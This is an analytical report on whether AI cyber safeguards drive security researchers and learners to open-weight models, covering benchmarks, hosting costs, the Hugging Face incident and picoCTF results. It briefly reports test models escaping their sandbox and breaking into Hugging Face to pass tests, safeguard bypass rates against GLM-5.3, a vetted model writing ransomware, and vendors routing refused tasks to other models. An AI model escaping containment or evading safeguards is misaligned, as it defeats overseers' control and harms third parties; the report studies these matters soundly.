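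The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, but a model may make the same mistake every time. Adding a different model can help. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten penetration-testing scenarios, including a bank and a camera. DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1, but it approached the problems differently, so the two together could do more than either alone.

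A good harness improves closed models as well. A tester with approved access to Mythos can build the same software around it and regain the lead. The harness argument is therefore strongest for people who can't get that access but have the skill to build a harness. Uren says experienced vulnerability researchers are getting better at using open-weight models to find bugs. Beginners usually depend on whatever free harness is available.

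### What it costs to run an open-weight model

Uren asks policymakers to prepare for a world in which everyone runs a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Current desktop hardware is far from able to do that. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, the compressed form in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. A good gaming graphics card holds 24 or 32 gigabytes. The model uses only 40 billion parameters for any one token, which saves computation, but the machine still needs all 753 billion in fast memory. People therefore run models of this size on servers with eight H200 chips, which together hold about 1,130 gigabytes.

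Kimi K3 is larger still. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the security company Irregular, which ran its own copy for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte each, the parameters would fill about 20 H200 chips. Storing each in half a byte would halve the hardware but might reduce quality. Z.ai also publishes GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, but even at half a byte each they would take up 160 gigabytes.

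In April, Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 H100s, an older type of chip, which would rent for around $10,000 a day. At $100 per chip per day, an eight-chip server for GLM-5.3 would cost about $800 a day, or $33 an hour, and somewhat more with newer chips. Renting it for a 48-hour weekend contest would cost about $1,600. A security firm could afford that for a sensitive client, but few students could.

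Lambert inferred that an open-weight Mythos would help the best attackers without arming "every teenager connected to the internet". But a teenager doesn't need to rent a whole server, because hosting companies share each server among many customers and charge them for the tokens they use. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written for GLM-5.3, and its coding subscriptions start at $18 a month. Renting a server costs $800 a day, which would buy more than 180 million written tokens. Self-hosting therefore makes financial sense only for heavy, steady use, though some firms will pay extra for secrecy.

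At AISI's average costs, 100 short tasks would come to about $28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $612 with GLM-5.2. A beginner's exercises are mostly easier than AISI's tasks, so they should cost less. Most students who use a large open-weight model will pay a host for access. They lose some of what makes open-weight models attractive, because the host can read their requests, add filters or close their accounts. CAISI downloaded the weights for its tests and warned that hosted versions might behave differently, particularly in what they refuse. A learner with no money, as purplesyringa once was, would have to use a free service or run a much smaller model on an ordinary computer, and the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 do not apply to either.

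### Which work an open-weight model can take over

A hosted open-weight model is good enough for introductory exercises, explanations and scripts. GLM-5.2 matched the frontier closed models of February 2026 on AISI's easier tasks, and beginners' exercises have not become harder since then. The choice of model matters more in difficult contests. CAISI tested models on 285 hard challenges from Arizona State University's training platform. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent, Opus 4.8 48 per cent, Mythos Preview 66 per cent and GPT-5.5 70 per cent. In a serious competition, a player relying on GLM-5.2 would have been at a clear disadvantage against a team with unrestricted access to GPT-5.5.

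However, few players have unrestricted access. CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these capability tests, but ran GLM-5.2 much as any user could. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks. The published scores therefore overstate how useful closed models are to people outside the verification programmes.

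This matters most for writing exploits for known flaws. Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable blocks such a request, scored 38.1 per cent on ExploitBench with its filters off, compared with 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. An unvetted researcher would therefore probably do better with GLM-5.3, even if Opus 4.8 answered the request. An independent bounty hunter in Anthropic's Defense tier might too, because that tier does not cover exploit development. An adult approved for OpenAI's Blue level could also try GPT-6 Sol, which refuses Blue members less often.

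Open-weight models are also a reasonable choice for reviewing source code and investigating break-ins. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) judged that early tests supported the claim that the model could assist with analysis, but not that it matched Mythos at building exploits or finding unknown flaws unaided. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap in building exploits. In heavily examined software such as Firefox, where the easy bugs are gone, the newest Mythos still finds flaws that other models miss. But a small company that has never had its code reviewed has plenty of easier bugs for an open-weight model to find.

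Open-weight models are weakest as substitutes in long operations and original research on hard targets. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to succeed at multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, a few months after closed models first did. It made progress on open-ended research into real targets but produced no verified results. Irregular thinks the model has enough security knowledge but is less reliable at keeping a long job on course and turning partial progress into a finished attack. An expert can supply some of that direction, but a firm that wants a model to work through a client's well-defended network on its own still has good reason to apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier or Daybreak Red.

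## Whether researchers are switching

Researchers could now do much of their work on open-weight models, but that doesn't mean the restrictions have made them switch. A move counts as displacement only if a closed model refuses a request, the user takes the work to an open-weight model, and they would otherwise have stayed with the closed one. The last condition is hard to establish because open-weight models are also cheaper and can run in private. The direct evidence is mainly first-hand accounts from 2026, the fullest of which comes from Hugging Face.

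### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards for the exercise, according to Cisco Talos. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the models found a flaw in their test environment, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release.

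Hugging Face knew none of this when it began to investigate. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the activity. To find out what the intruder had touched, the security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events.

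The team first gave the log to frontier models from commercial providers. It was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure doesn't name the models, but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that they "largely refused". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

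Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so. OpenAI announced the connection the next day and said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. By then, Hugging Face had finished the log analysis described in its disclosure.

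The restriction very probably caused Hugging Face to switch to GLM-5.2. The company knew that the log contained stolen credentials, and it knows better than most companies what open-weight models cost to run. It still tried the closed models first, so privacy and price weren't enough to make it start with GLM-5.2. It describes keeping the attacker's data in-house as "a second benefit", which is consistent with privacy being a secondary reason.

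It is less clear how far the case applies to other people. Hugging Face was responding to a break-in, whereas the researchers at the centre of this debate look for new flaws and write exploits. The two kinds of work involve similar material, and safeguards can block both, but the most accessible tier of Anthropic's present vetting programme covers incident response and malware analysis and not exploit development. A company in Hugging Face's position could now apply for that tier in advance. If it hasn't, its work may still be interrupted. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* warned in October that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by ordinary users.

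WWT therefore advises every company that defends software to have at least one verified account before its next incident, while Hugging Face recommends having a capable open-weight model tested and ready. A company could do both, and the open-weight model would also help if the logs were too sensitive to send outside the company.

Few companies could have switched as quickly as Hugging Face did. Cisco Talos points out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and says the switch still delayed the company's response. Commenters on the disclosure disagreed about whether a small firm could do the same. One asked whether anything less than a server with eight high-end chips would be useful, and another replied that four much smaller machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough. A firm that had to work out what hardware it needed during an attack would probably go back to reading logs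 by hand.

Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the lesson. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has built the business around open-source AI and has opposed policies that would restrict it. Four days after the disclosure, the company's site carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to self-hosting an open-weight model for defense. Yet Hugging Face wrote in the disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Some people who have since cited the disclosure were less cautious. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, took it as proof that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty.

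Another reason to use open-weight models in an emergency, Delangue told Forlini, is that a closed provider might flag the account. A security team worried about this may never send the provider a request. The restrictions would still have caused the team's move to an open-weight model, but there would be no refusal in the logs.

Sherman argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused. He overlooks open-weight models from other countries, which might have handled the log analysis even if they were weaker than GLM-5.2. Hugging Face needed a model without the provider's filters, and GLM-5.2 was a good option at the time.

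### Andrew Ng's security review

Ng had a similar experience soon afterwards, as he describes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026). He and Rohit Prasad had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that produces documents, sends messages and updates calendars. They tried to check its code for security flaws using Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex competently mapped out possible attack routes but declined to go further. Claude Code flagged the request and proposed continuing with a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, using OpenWorker itself as the harness.

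Here too the team tried closed models first and switched after being refused, so the restriction was probably the immediate cause. But with Claude, the team could have let an older, weaker model continue the work, as many blocked users presumably do. Ng doesn't report how many flaws the open-weight models found, so it's hard to judge whether they produced a better review than the older Claude model would have.

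Anthropic's October rules allow every user to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Ng's review seems to fit that description, in which case Claude's refusal was a mistake and not a deliberate limit on offensive work. The refusal also came within weeks of Fable's return with the classifier that flagged more harmless requests. The same review might well go through today, but a penetration tester's request for an exploit probably would not, so Ng's case is a poor guide to what penetration testers will do.

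Ng is also promoting OpenWorker, and in the same letter he urges readers to keep campaigning for open-weight models in Washington. This doesn't make his account doubtful, but it does mean that the two best-documented moves after a refusal come from organisations that already favoured open-weight models and had the staff to use them. A hospital's security team that met the same refusal might have waited for approval or given up.

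### What offensive researchers report

The picture is more mixed among people who find flaws and write exploits for a living. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, a brief on a July TechCrunch article, states that the limits hinder both defenders and offensive researchers. That claim alone doesn't show whether researchers are changing tools.

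InternetUA went further that month, reporting that some teams move to local open-weight models after a refusal. Its example is Crowdfense, where Paolo Stagno's colleagues work locally to keep their exploits secret. An unreported flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and its value depends on nobody else knowing about it. Stagno's colleagues still use frontier cloud models, mostly for reverse engineering.

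Displacement is hard to study because the most secret tasks are also the ones that safeguards block. Crowdfense uses Claude for reverse engineering but does its exploit work on a local system, for secrecy, according to Stagno. An outsider could easily conclude that refusals were the reason.

The other two specialists in the article, Chris Anley of NCC Group and Chris Thompson of RemoteThreat, don't say that they have switched themselves. Thompson's remark about the GLM models was about specialists in general. His view deserves some weight because he knows the profession, but he didn't say how many specialists had switched.

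Some researchers don't switch after being blocked. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes how a security researcher ran into Anthropic's new safeguards in April. The researcher asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. Claude Code returned an error that linked to the Cyber Verification Program and suggested trying an older Claude model if the problem persisted. The researcher was approved for dual-use work a few days later and carried on with Opus 4.7.

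The researcher found that Anthropic's vetting was not very robust, and reports that after approval the model would write ransomware, which the rules still prohibited. But the account supports the companies' case on switching, because an honest user was blocked, proved who they were and kept using Claude. The researcher already worked in the field and had relevant experience to list on the form.

Others object to the exemption form itself. In November a product engineer asked Claude Code to check a project for easy security improvements. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards interrupted the repair. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer complains that applying for an exemption from the safeguards means waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention and handing over an identity document, with no promise of approval.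 The engineer also describes earlier blocks when trying to find out whether attackers could adapt a published exploit to the company's own services.

Such a user may qualify easily and still not apply. A company that counted only rejected applications would miss the engineer. The complaint appeared in the same month that Fable 5.2 came out with fewer blocks, so either Fable 5.2 still made some false blocks or the engineer was using another Claude model.

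### Security vendors that add a second model

Companies that sell security products have responded more systematically, designing them to work with several models. TechTarget reported in September that 15 vendors had formed the Agentic SOC Alliance two months earlier. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks.) The alliance proposes to keep a customer's security data and rules separate from the AI model, so the software can send a task to another model if the first one refuses it.

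Engineers at ExtraHop, which sells threat-detection software, asked AI agents to investigate signs that somebody was exploiting a known Windows flaw, and many of the models refused. The team eventually got most of them to complete the job, but one major model refused throughout. ExtraHop therefore needed an alternative to that model, but not necessarily an open-weight one, since other closed models might have done the work.

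Refusals are only one reason for such designs. Palo Alto Networks found in its tests that no model detected more than 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and that the major models found surprisingly different ones. A vendor might therefore combine models to catch more flaws. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, mentioned changes in access as well as interrupted tasks. After the June withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, vendors could see the risk of relying on one supplier even if no model had refused their requests. They also have a commercial interest in describing that risk, because customers might pay for protection against it.

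Cisco Talos, itself part of a company that sells security products, tells security teams to begin by auditing their refusal rate. This would be more informative than another round of anecdotes, but the rate needs a companion figure. With *r* again as the share of requests that a closed model refuses, let *m* be the share of those refused requests that the team then sends to an open-weight model. The share of its work that refusals move is

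*r* × *m*

Even a high refusal rate may move little work to open-weight models. If a model refuses 20 per cent of a team's requests and the team sends a quarter of those to an open-weight model, refusals have moved 5 per cent of the work. The team may send the other refused requests to a weaker Claude model or a rival closed one, or do the work by hand, which Talos gives as the usual result of a refusal. This calculation leaves out people who never send a request because they expect a refusal or fear for their account.

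Talos suggests that industries might eventually share the cost of an unrestricted model, run by the groups through which companies already exchange threat information. Talos calls this the most speculative of its options, but if it happened, *m* could rise sharply for organisations that can't afford their own servers.

### What usage charts, downloads and credits can reveal

In July Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that GLM-5.2 had quickly climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. They linked the Hugging Face incident to fears that American safeguards could drive customers to Chinese rivals. But they also reported that Chinese open-source models were gaining ground in Silicon Valley because they nearly matched American ones at coding and agent work for less money. GLM-5.2 was only a month old and had prominent admirers, including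 the head of the software company Snowflake, so it would very likely have climbed the charts even if Claude had never refused a security request.

Security researchers are also a small minority of the people writing software with AI, so a shift in which models they use would barely show in an overall chart. Suppose, with invented figures, that they account for 2 per cent of all requests on a marketplace. If half of them moved to GLM-5.2 overnight, its share would rise by only one percentage point, which a price cut could easily produce or cancel. To detect displacement, a marketplace would need to separate security work from other requests, preferably by following the same accounts over time. The clearest evidence would be an account that got a refusal from Claude and sent the same request to an open-weight model a few minutes later.

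Download counts are flawed in a different way, because one download can serve an entire company, an automated system may fetch the same files repeatedly, and people who use a hosted copy download nothing. Sherman lists downloads by country among the single figures that commentators use to simplify the US-China rivalry. Download counts are even less suited to showing why a particular researcher chose a model.

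Credits in vulnerability reports come closer to real security work, since they concern flaws in actual software. But they often name who found the flaw and not the tools used. When they do point to a model, its developer may have run the scan. Anthropic's 442 entries in the public register and the more than 2,400 flaws that Z.ai attributes to its GLM models come largely from scans of this kind. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, but that figure covers selected organisations with access and doesn't show what everyone else uses. Credits would be useful if independent researchers routinely stated which model had helped them and whether they had tried another first.

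A survey could ask about motives directly, but the wording would matter. Asking "Have you switched to an open-weight model?" would group Stagno's colleagues with Ng's. A better survey would ask researchers about the last legitimate request that a closed model refused, what they did next, and whether they would return if the block were removed. The sample should include people who have had no refusals, since they rarely post complaints.

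The published accounts show that restrictions sometimes move work to open-weight models, and that some researchers facing the same restrictions don't switch. We can't tell from them how common either outcome is, because people tend to write about a refusal when it has annoyed them or supports something they already believe, and the researchers with the most to hide have good reason not to write about their work at all.

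### Three changes in access as natural experiments

Access to Claude for security work changed several times in 2026, including when Anthropic introduced its new safeguards in April and when Fable returned in July with a stricter classifier. These changes can be treated as natural experiments, which are events that change conditions for some people and not others without a researcher arranging it. If restrictions drive people to open-weight models, each of the three changes below should have had a different effect.

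| Change | Effect on access | What displacement would predict |
|---|---|---|
| June: withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone lost both models for about two and a half weeks | Security work moves to open-weight models, and some of it returns in July |
| October: expansion of the verification programme | Individuals could apply to use Mythos | Eligible researchers reduce their use of open-weight models more than ineligible ones |
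| November: release of Fable 5.2 | Fewer cyber requests blocked, with no application needed | Users who had many false blocks return, while penetration testers mostly don't |

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because open-weight models were improving all year. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a comparison group. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the share of security work that people do on open-weight models before and after the event, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ the same shares for some other kind of work, such as ordinary programming. The estimated effect is

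(*S*₂ − *S*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Suppose the open-weight share of security work rises from 20 to 32 per cent after a new restriction, while the share of ordinary programming rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Security work has gained 12 points and programming eight, so the estimated effect of the restriction is four points. This is right only if the two shares would have risen equally without the restriction, and there is a different reason to doubt that assumption for each of the three events.

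In June, the government's order restricted Fable for foreign nationals, and security experts warned that it could backfire, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for all users, CyberScoop reported. This makes ordinary programming unsuitable as a comparison, because programmers lost Fable too, and subtracting their move to other models would hide part of the effect on security researchers.

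*GLM 5.2 (744B) MIT Open Model After Claude Ban* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 became freely available within hours of the action against Fable, so a researcher who tried it that weekend may have been replacing Fable, or may just have been curious about a new model. Fable had also been public for only a few days, so few people had come to depend on it.

A better comparison is between users who regained Mythos 5 at different times. Some American infrastructure operators regained it before partners in other countries did, and GLM-5.2 was available to both groups throughout. If the foreign partners used open-weight models more during their extra wait, and less once they regained Mythos, the restriction would be the most likely explanation. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because large organisations can take longer than the extra wait to approve a new model, especially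 a Chinese one that needs its own server.

Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July, so anyone who had left in June only because the model was unavailable could return. If people kept using GLM-5.2 after that, it would be some evidence that a temporary restriction can have lasting effects on habits, though the stricter new classifier would also give them a reason to stay away.

The programme's expansion in October is a closer test of the present dispute, since it changed who could get looser safeguards. Comparing approved researchers with unapproved ones would probably exaggerate the programme's effect, because people who apply are likely to prefer Claude already. It would be fairer to compare everyone who became eligible with everyone who didn't, whether or not they applied. For example, an independent bounty hunter who mainly confirms flaws gained a route to suitable access,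 but one who mainly writes exploits did not.

The release of GLM-5.3 in August complicates this comparison. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own. They also bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their findings would have given any exploit writer a reason to try the model. If exploit writers then took up GLM-5.3 faster than people who confirm flaws, the gap between the groups would widen even if the programme had no effect, and the estimate would overstate the effect of Anthropic's vetting.

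A study could compare researchers who applied in the same week but waited different lengths of time for a decision, partly because reviewers were busy. If those still waiting used open-weight models more, and the difference disappeared as they were approved, self-selection would be a less plausible explanation. The study would still have to account for strong applicants getting faster decisions. It would also need to track all Claude models together. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* lists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models under the programme but not Fable, so an approved researcher who stops using Fable may simply have moved to Mythos.

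Fable 5.2 reached everybody at once in November, so researchers can't compare eligible users with ineligible ones. But some users had more to gain than others, and Anthropic could compare those who were often blocked on Fable 5.1 with those who rarely were. If false blocks were driving people away, use of Claude for security work should recover more in the first group. Penetration testers are a useful check, because the classifiers still block their work on purpose. If they returned in the same numbers as ordinary programmers, the fall in blocks probably wasn't the reason.

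The most likely alternative explanation is that Fable 5.2 is better than its predecessor, which would attract both groups. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month, which drew some users toward open-weight models. Only a few weeks have passed, so a security team that bought hardware in September because of refusals may not have reconsidered yet.

Anthropic can see which users it blocked and whether they came back, but not what they used in the meantime. A marketplace such as OpenRouter can see some accounts move between closed and open-weight models, but it would have to infer which requests were security work. Neither company can observe a researcher who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server. A study based only on their records would therefore tend to undercount switching at well-equipped firms, so it would also need to survey them.

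## How newcomers learn to hack and what model access changes

Most beginners have no model to switch from, so the restrictions can affect only how they learn and which model they try first. Several studies of hacking contests cover how beginners learn with AI, but nearly all their data predate the restrictions.

### Contests, practice sites and bounties

Most CTFs use a format called Jeopardy, in which players pick separate problems from a board and earn points for each hidden string, or flag, they find. A forensics problem might hide the flag in a server log, while a "pwn" problem requires a working exploit against a program with a memory bug. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) says players learn by trying a problem, failing, reading somebody else's write-up of the solution, and eventually publishing write-ups and setting problems for others. Debono, who works for OtterSec,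 a security firm that sponsors contests, says the overwhelming majority of players are students.

Practice sites offer similar problems without a deadline. Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF is the largest contest for school and college students, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). It used to close its problems when the annual contest ended. Kearns, Jones and colleagues report in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026) that 39,349 people took part in the 2019 contest. The university then reopened the problems for practice, and by late 2020 the site had 115,879 registered users and teachers had set up 2,227 classrooms. The 122 problems worked rather like a course, since players had to complete nine earlier steps to reach either of the two most advanced ones.

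A contest problem always has a solution that its author knows, whereas a bounty hunter may search a company's website for weeks and find nothing. A successful bounty report, however, brings money and sometimes a public credit that an employer can check. Contests also bring students and employers together. The 2025 event of CSAW, a student-run competition series with more than 3,000 participants, included a career fair in Brooklyn and a talk called "From Pwn to Paycheck" (CSAW, 2026).

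People learn much of this without a teacher. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) surveyed 29 people who had tried problems from Austria's national contest. Of these, 93 per cent had learned partly by self-study, 55 per cent through formal education and 31 per cent on the job. A scheme that gives organisations the widest access suits self-taught people badly.

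### Six years of picoCTF results

Kearns and colleagues analyzed picoCTF contests from 2021 to 2026. They work at CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF. The 2026 contest lasted ten days and drew 14,286 participants, including 4,338 middle and high school students, in 2,978 teams. Results near the top of the rankings changed abruptly that year.

| Year | Hard problems solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams that finished within 24 hours |
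|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

(The 2022 contest had a larger set of problems, so its points gap is not comparable with the others. Contests before 2025 lasted 14 days.)

In 2026, all of the top 50 teams solved every problem and tied on points, so only speed separated them. The median time until any team solved a hard problem fell to five minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years. That figure reflects only the fastest of almost 3,000 teams, so a handful of players with good AI agents could have produced it.

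The change was widespread. On average, more than 18 per cent of the field solved each hard problem, up from between 5 and 7 per cent. Half of American school teams solved at least one hard problem, compared with about a fifth in 2025. Nearly half of active first-time players did so, compared with between 20 and 26 per cent in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible cause, but they did not observe which tools anyone used. They reject three other explanations. They say the problems were no easier than before. Leaked answers usually cause a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves began as soon as the contest opened. They also argue that more talented newcomers would have raised everyone's performance, yet returning players lost ground. This last argument is weak, because returning players would lose ground in the rankings if the newcomers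 were stronger for any reason.

The timing supports the AI explanation better. Keane Lucas, a researcher at Anthropic, entered Claude in the 2025 contest on a whim, and it finished in the top 3 per cent, according to DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025). A capable model therefore existed a year before the results changed. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of the leading team TheHackersCrew, dates the turning point to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out between the 2025 and 2026 contests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a player could start one copy of the model for each problem, wait an hour, then work on whatever was left.

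Some players barely supervised their agents. Several told CyLab that an agent had found a fake flag in an online collection and submitted it without checking. They complained about being disqualified and asked CyLab to get the collections removed. Kearns and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it shows that a few players didn't know where their own answers came from.

The study can't show what the restrictions did, because players could still use Opus 4.6, which had no security classifiers.

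### Whether returning players stopped improving

The most worrying result is that people returning for a second contest have become less likely to improve. Before AI tools were widely available, 84 per cent of them improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41 per cent of those whose second contest came after 2023. One possible explanation is that the later group let AI do the work and learned less.

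But a percentile compares a player with everyone else, so it can fall even when the player improves. Suppose a student solves 20 problems one year and beats 60 per cent of the field, then solves 25 the next year but beats only 55 per cent because the field has also improved. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this effect but judge it too small to explain the whole 43-point difference.

The two groups also differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. The earlier group is 800 people who played in 2021 and again in 2022, the year of the larger problem set. Kearns and colleagues leave that year out when they compare newcomers. The later group has 3,824 people and probably includes more casual players. It also seems to cover second contests in 2024 and 2025, when results on hard problems still looked fairly normal, so the drop from 84 to 41 per cent doesn't closely match the timing of the jump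 in 2026.

A short test without AI would be more informative than any of these comparisons, because it would show what returning players could do alone. CyLab plans something similar, including problems that require players to explain their method and its limits. It also plans badges for progress through its courses, so it has some stake in the conclusion that contest scores alone are no longer enough.

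### What a contest result tells an employer

A high CTF rank used to suggest that a candidate understood how systems break. After the 2026 results, it may mean only that the candidate had a good agent and enough money to run it. *The CTF scene is dead* calls open online contests "pay-to-win" and says that recruiting by CTF performance is becoming less meaningful. But in Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a BSidesSF player who saw no chance of competing without an agent describes running Opus 4.6 on a plan that cost only $100 a month. The plan's weekly allowance was just enough for the contest.

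Gated access also distorts the rankings of online contests. GPT-5.5 without its filters solved far more of CAISI's hard problems than the open-weight GLM-5.2 did, so if a vetted professional and a 16-year-old enter the same contest, the ranking will partly reflect who could pass an identity check. An employer who hires from that ranking would favour people who already have access, even if the teenager understands the problems better.

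Organisers are trying to make contest results informative again. Debono suggests more on-site contests, where staff can enforce a ban on AI, and live rounds in which players share their screens. OtterSec has committed $100,000 to new formats. In one new format, which Debono ran in June, teams took apart a shooting game and wrote bots to beat other teams' bots, so strategy counted as well as finding a flaw. Debono says the scoreboard reflected each team's effort, but admits it isn't clear how to apply the idea to web, cryptography or pwn problems.

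*Chain of Thought F's everybody*, by Apvrille and Cauquil, lists measures other contests tried in 2026. The French contest FCSC tried to detect AI agents, and Hack10 blocked AI traffic. Insomni'hack planted a file of instructions meant to disrupt agents. NorthSec let players use AI but asked them to declare it. A determined cheat could get around any of these measures, but an employer can still learn a good deal from a local contest with 50 people in a room.

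### When AI replaces practice and when it gets people started

A capable model may solve exercises that a beginner would otherwise have practised on, or it may help someone start who would otherwise have given up. Both can happen whether the model's weights are open or closed. If the model's safeguards block an exercise, the learner may switch to a different model. Of these three effects, only the switch is caused by the restrictions.

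*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) offers the best look at actual conversations between players and AI models. Xi, Shao and colleagues ran contests at CSAW from 2023 to 2025 in which players had to use AI and hand in their logs. In the main 2025 contest, which had 16 problems, 22 teams handed in valid work. The 17 teams that talked to a model and ran the tools themselves solved 2.7 problems on average. Two teams with fully autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined both methods averaged 7.7. The last two groups are tiny, and the teams that built agents probably knew more to begin with.

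Xi and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 classify 48 of the conversations by how much of the thinking the person did. Two people checked 15 of its labels and agreed with 12.

| Who did the thinking | Conversations | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model | 29 | 1.8 |
| The person directed, the model carried out | 11 | 8.1 |
| Shared | 7 | 10.3 |
| Mostly the person | 1 | Not given |

In 60 per cent of the conversations, a player pasted in a problem and asked for the answer, usually in one or two messages. Those players probably learned less than the ones who spent ten exchanges testing ideas. But Xi and colleagues didn't test anyone before and after, and a contest gives people a reason to take shortcuts that they might not take at home. Schachner and Wachter cite a study outside security in which people who used AI to work with an unfamiliar software library developed less skill with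 it, and the time they saved was not statistically significant.

The evidence that AI lowers the entry barrier comes mainly from one learner. She was one of the Austrian study's two authors, an undergraduate with about six years' experience running computer systems but none in hacking. Over almost a year, she worked through contest problems with an open-source harness called Cybersecurity AI (CAI). She then tried five problems from the national contest and solved four. On several of them, her results put her among the intermediate players in the survey.

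She needed more attempts than most. On a memory-corruption problem called CorpoFeed, she took seven hours and 19 attempts, while the surveyed players averaged under two hours and about four attempts. CAI couldn't operate the debugger properly, so she had to calculate a position in memory by hand. She spent ten hours on a cryptography problem without solving it. She solved a hard reverse-engineering problem in four hours, compared with an average of nearly eight, but very few people in the survey had tried it.

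Before the study, one participant hadn't known "how and where to start". Afterwards she said she could do beginner problems without help. The model had given her an overview of possible approaches and broken each problem into small steps. Nobody tested her account, and her work experience must have helped. But not knowing where to start is a common reason for giving up, and a learner without a teacher has few other ways to get past this.

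Teachers disagree less about AI than the contest players do, perhaps because they don't have to rank competitors. At Syracuse University in April 2026, 20 students worked on ten problems and were allowed to use AI assistants. The organiser, Endadul Hoque, said he wanted to see whether AI made students think harder or merely finish sooner (Dunbar, 2026, *When AI Enters the Arena*). His colleagues favour teaching the fundamentals and the use of AI together.

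### Which beginner exercises the safeguards block

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a fuller list of what its classifiers were meant to stop. The high-risk dual-use category covers bug bounties and password attacks as well as exploits. A milder category, "low-risk dual use", includes scanning public systems. These requests often get through, although the safety margin catches a large fraction. The mildest category, "benign", covers education, certifications, log analysis and questions about historical vulnerabilities.

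The Austrian study's exercises are a fair sample of what beginners attempt. Anthropic's list doesn't mention contest problems, so the last column is an inference from the list's wording.

| Exercise | What the player does | Likely response from Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Viva la Log Fiesta | Reads the log of a hacked server | Helps |
| All About that Base | Undoes several layers of encoding | Probably helps |
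| 60-seconds-to-flag | Works out how a Windows program runs | Probably helps |
| KDF_Dream | Attacks the encryption in a messaging program | Uncertain |
| Cyber-Gateway | Gets round a web application's limits on requests | Probably blocks |
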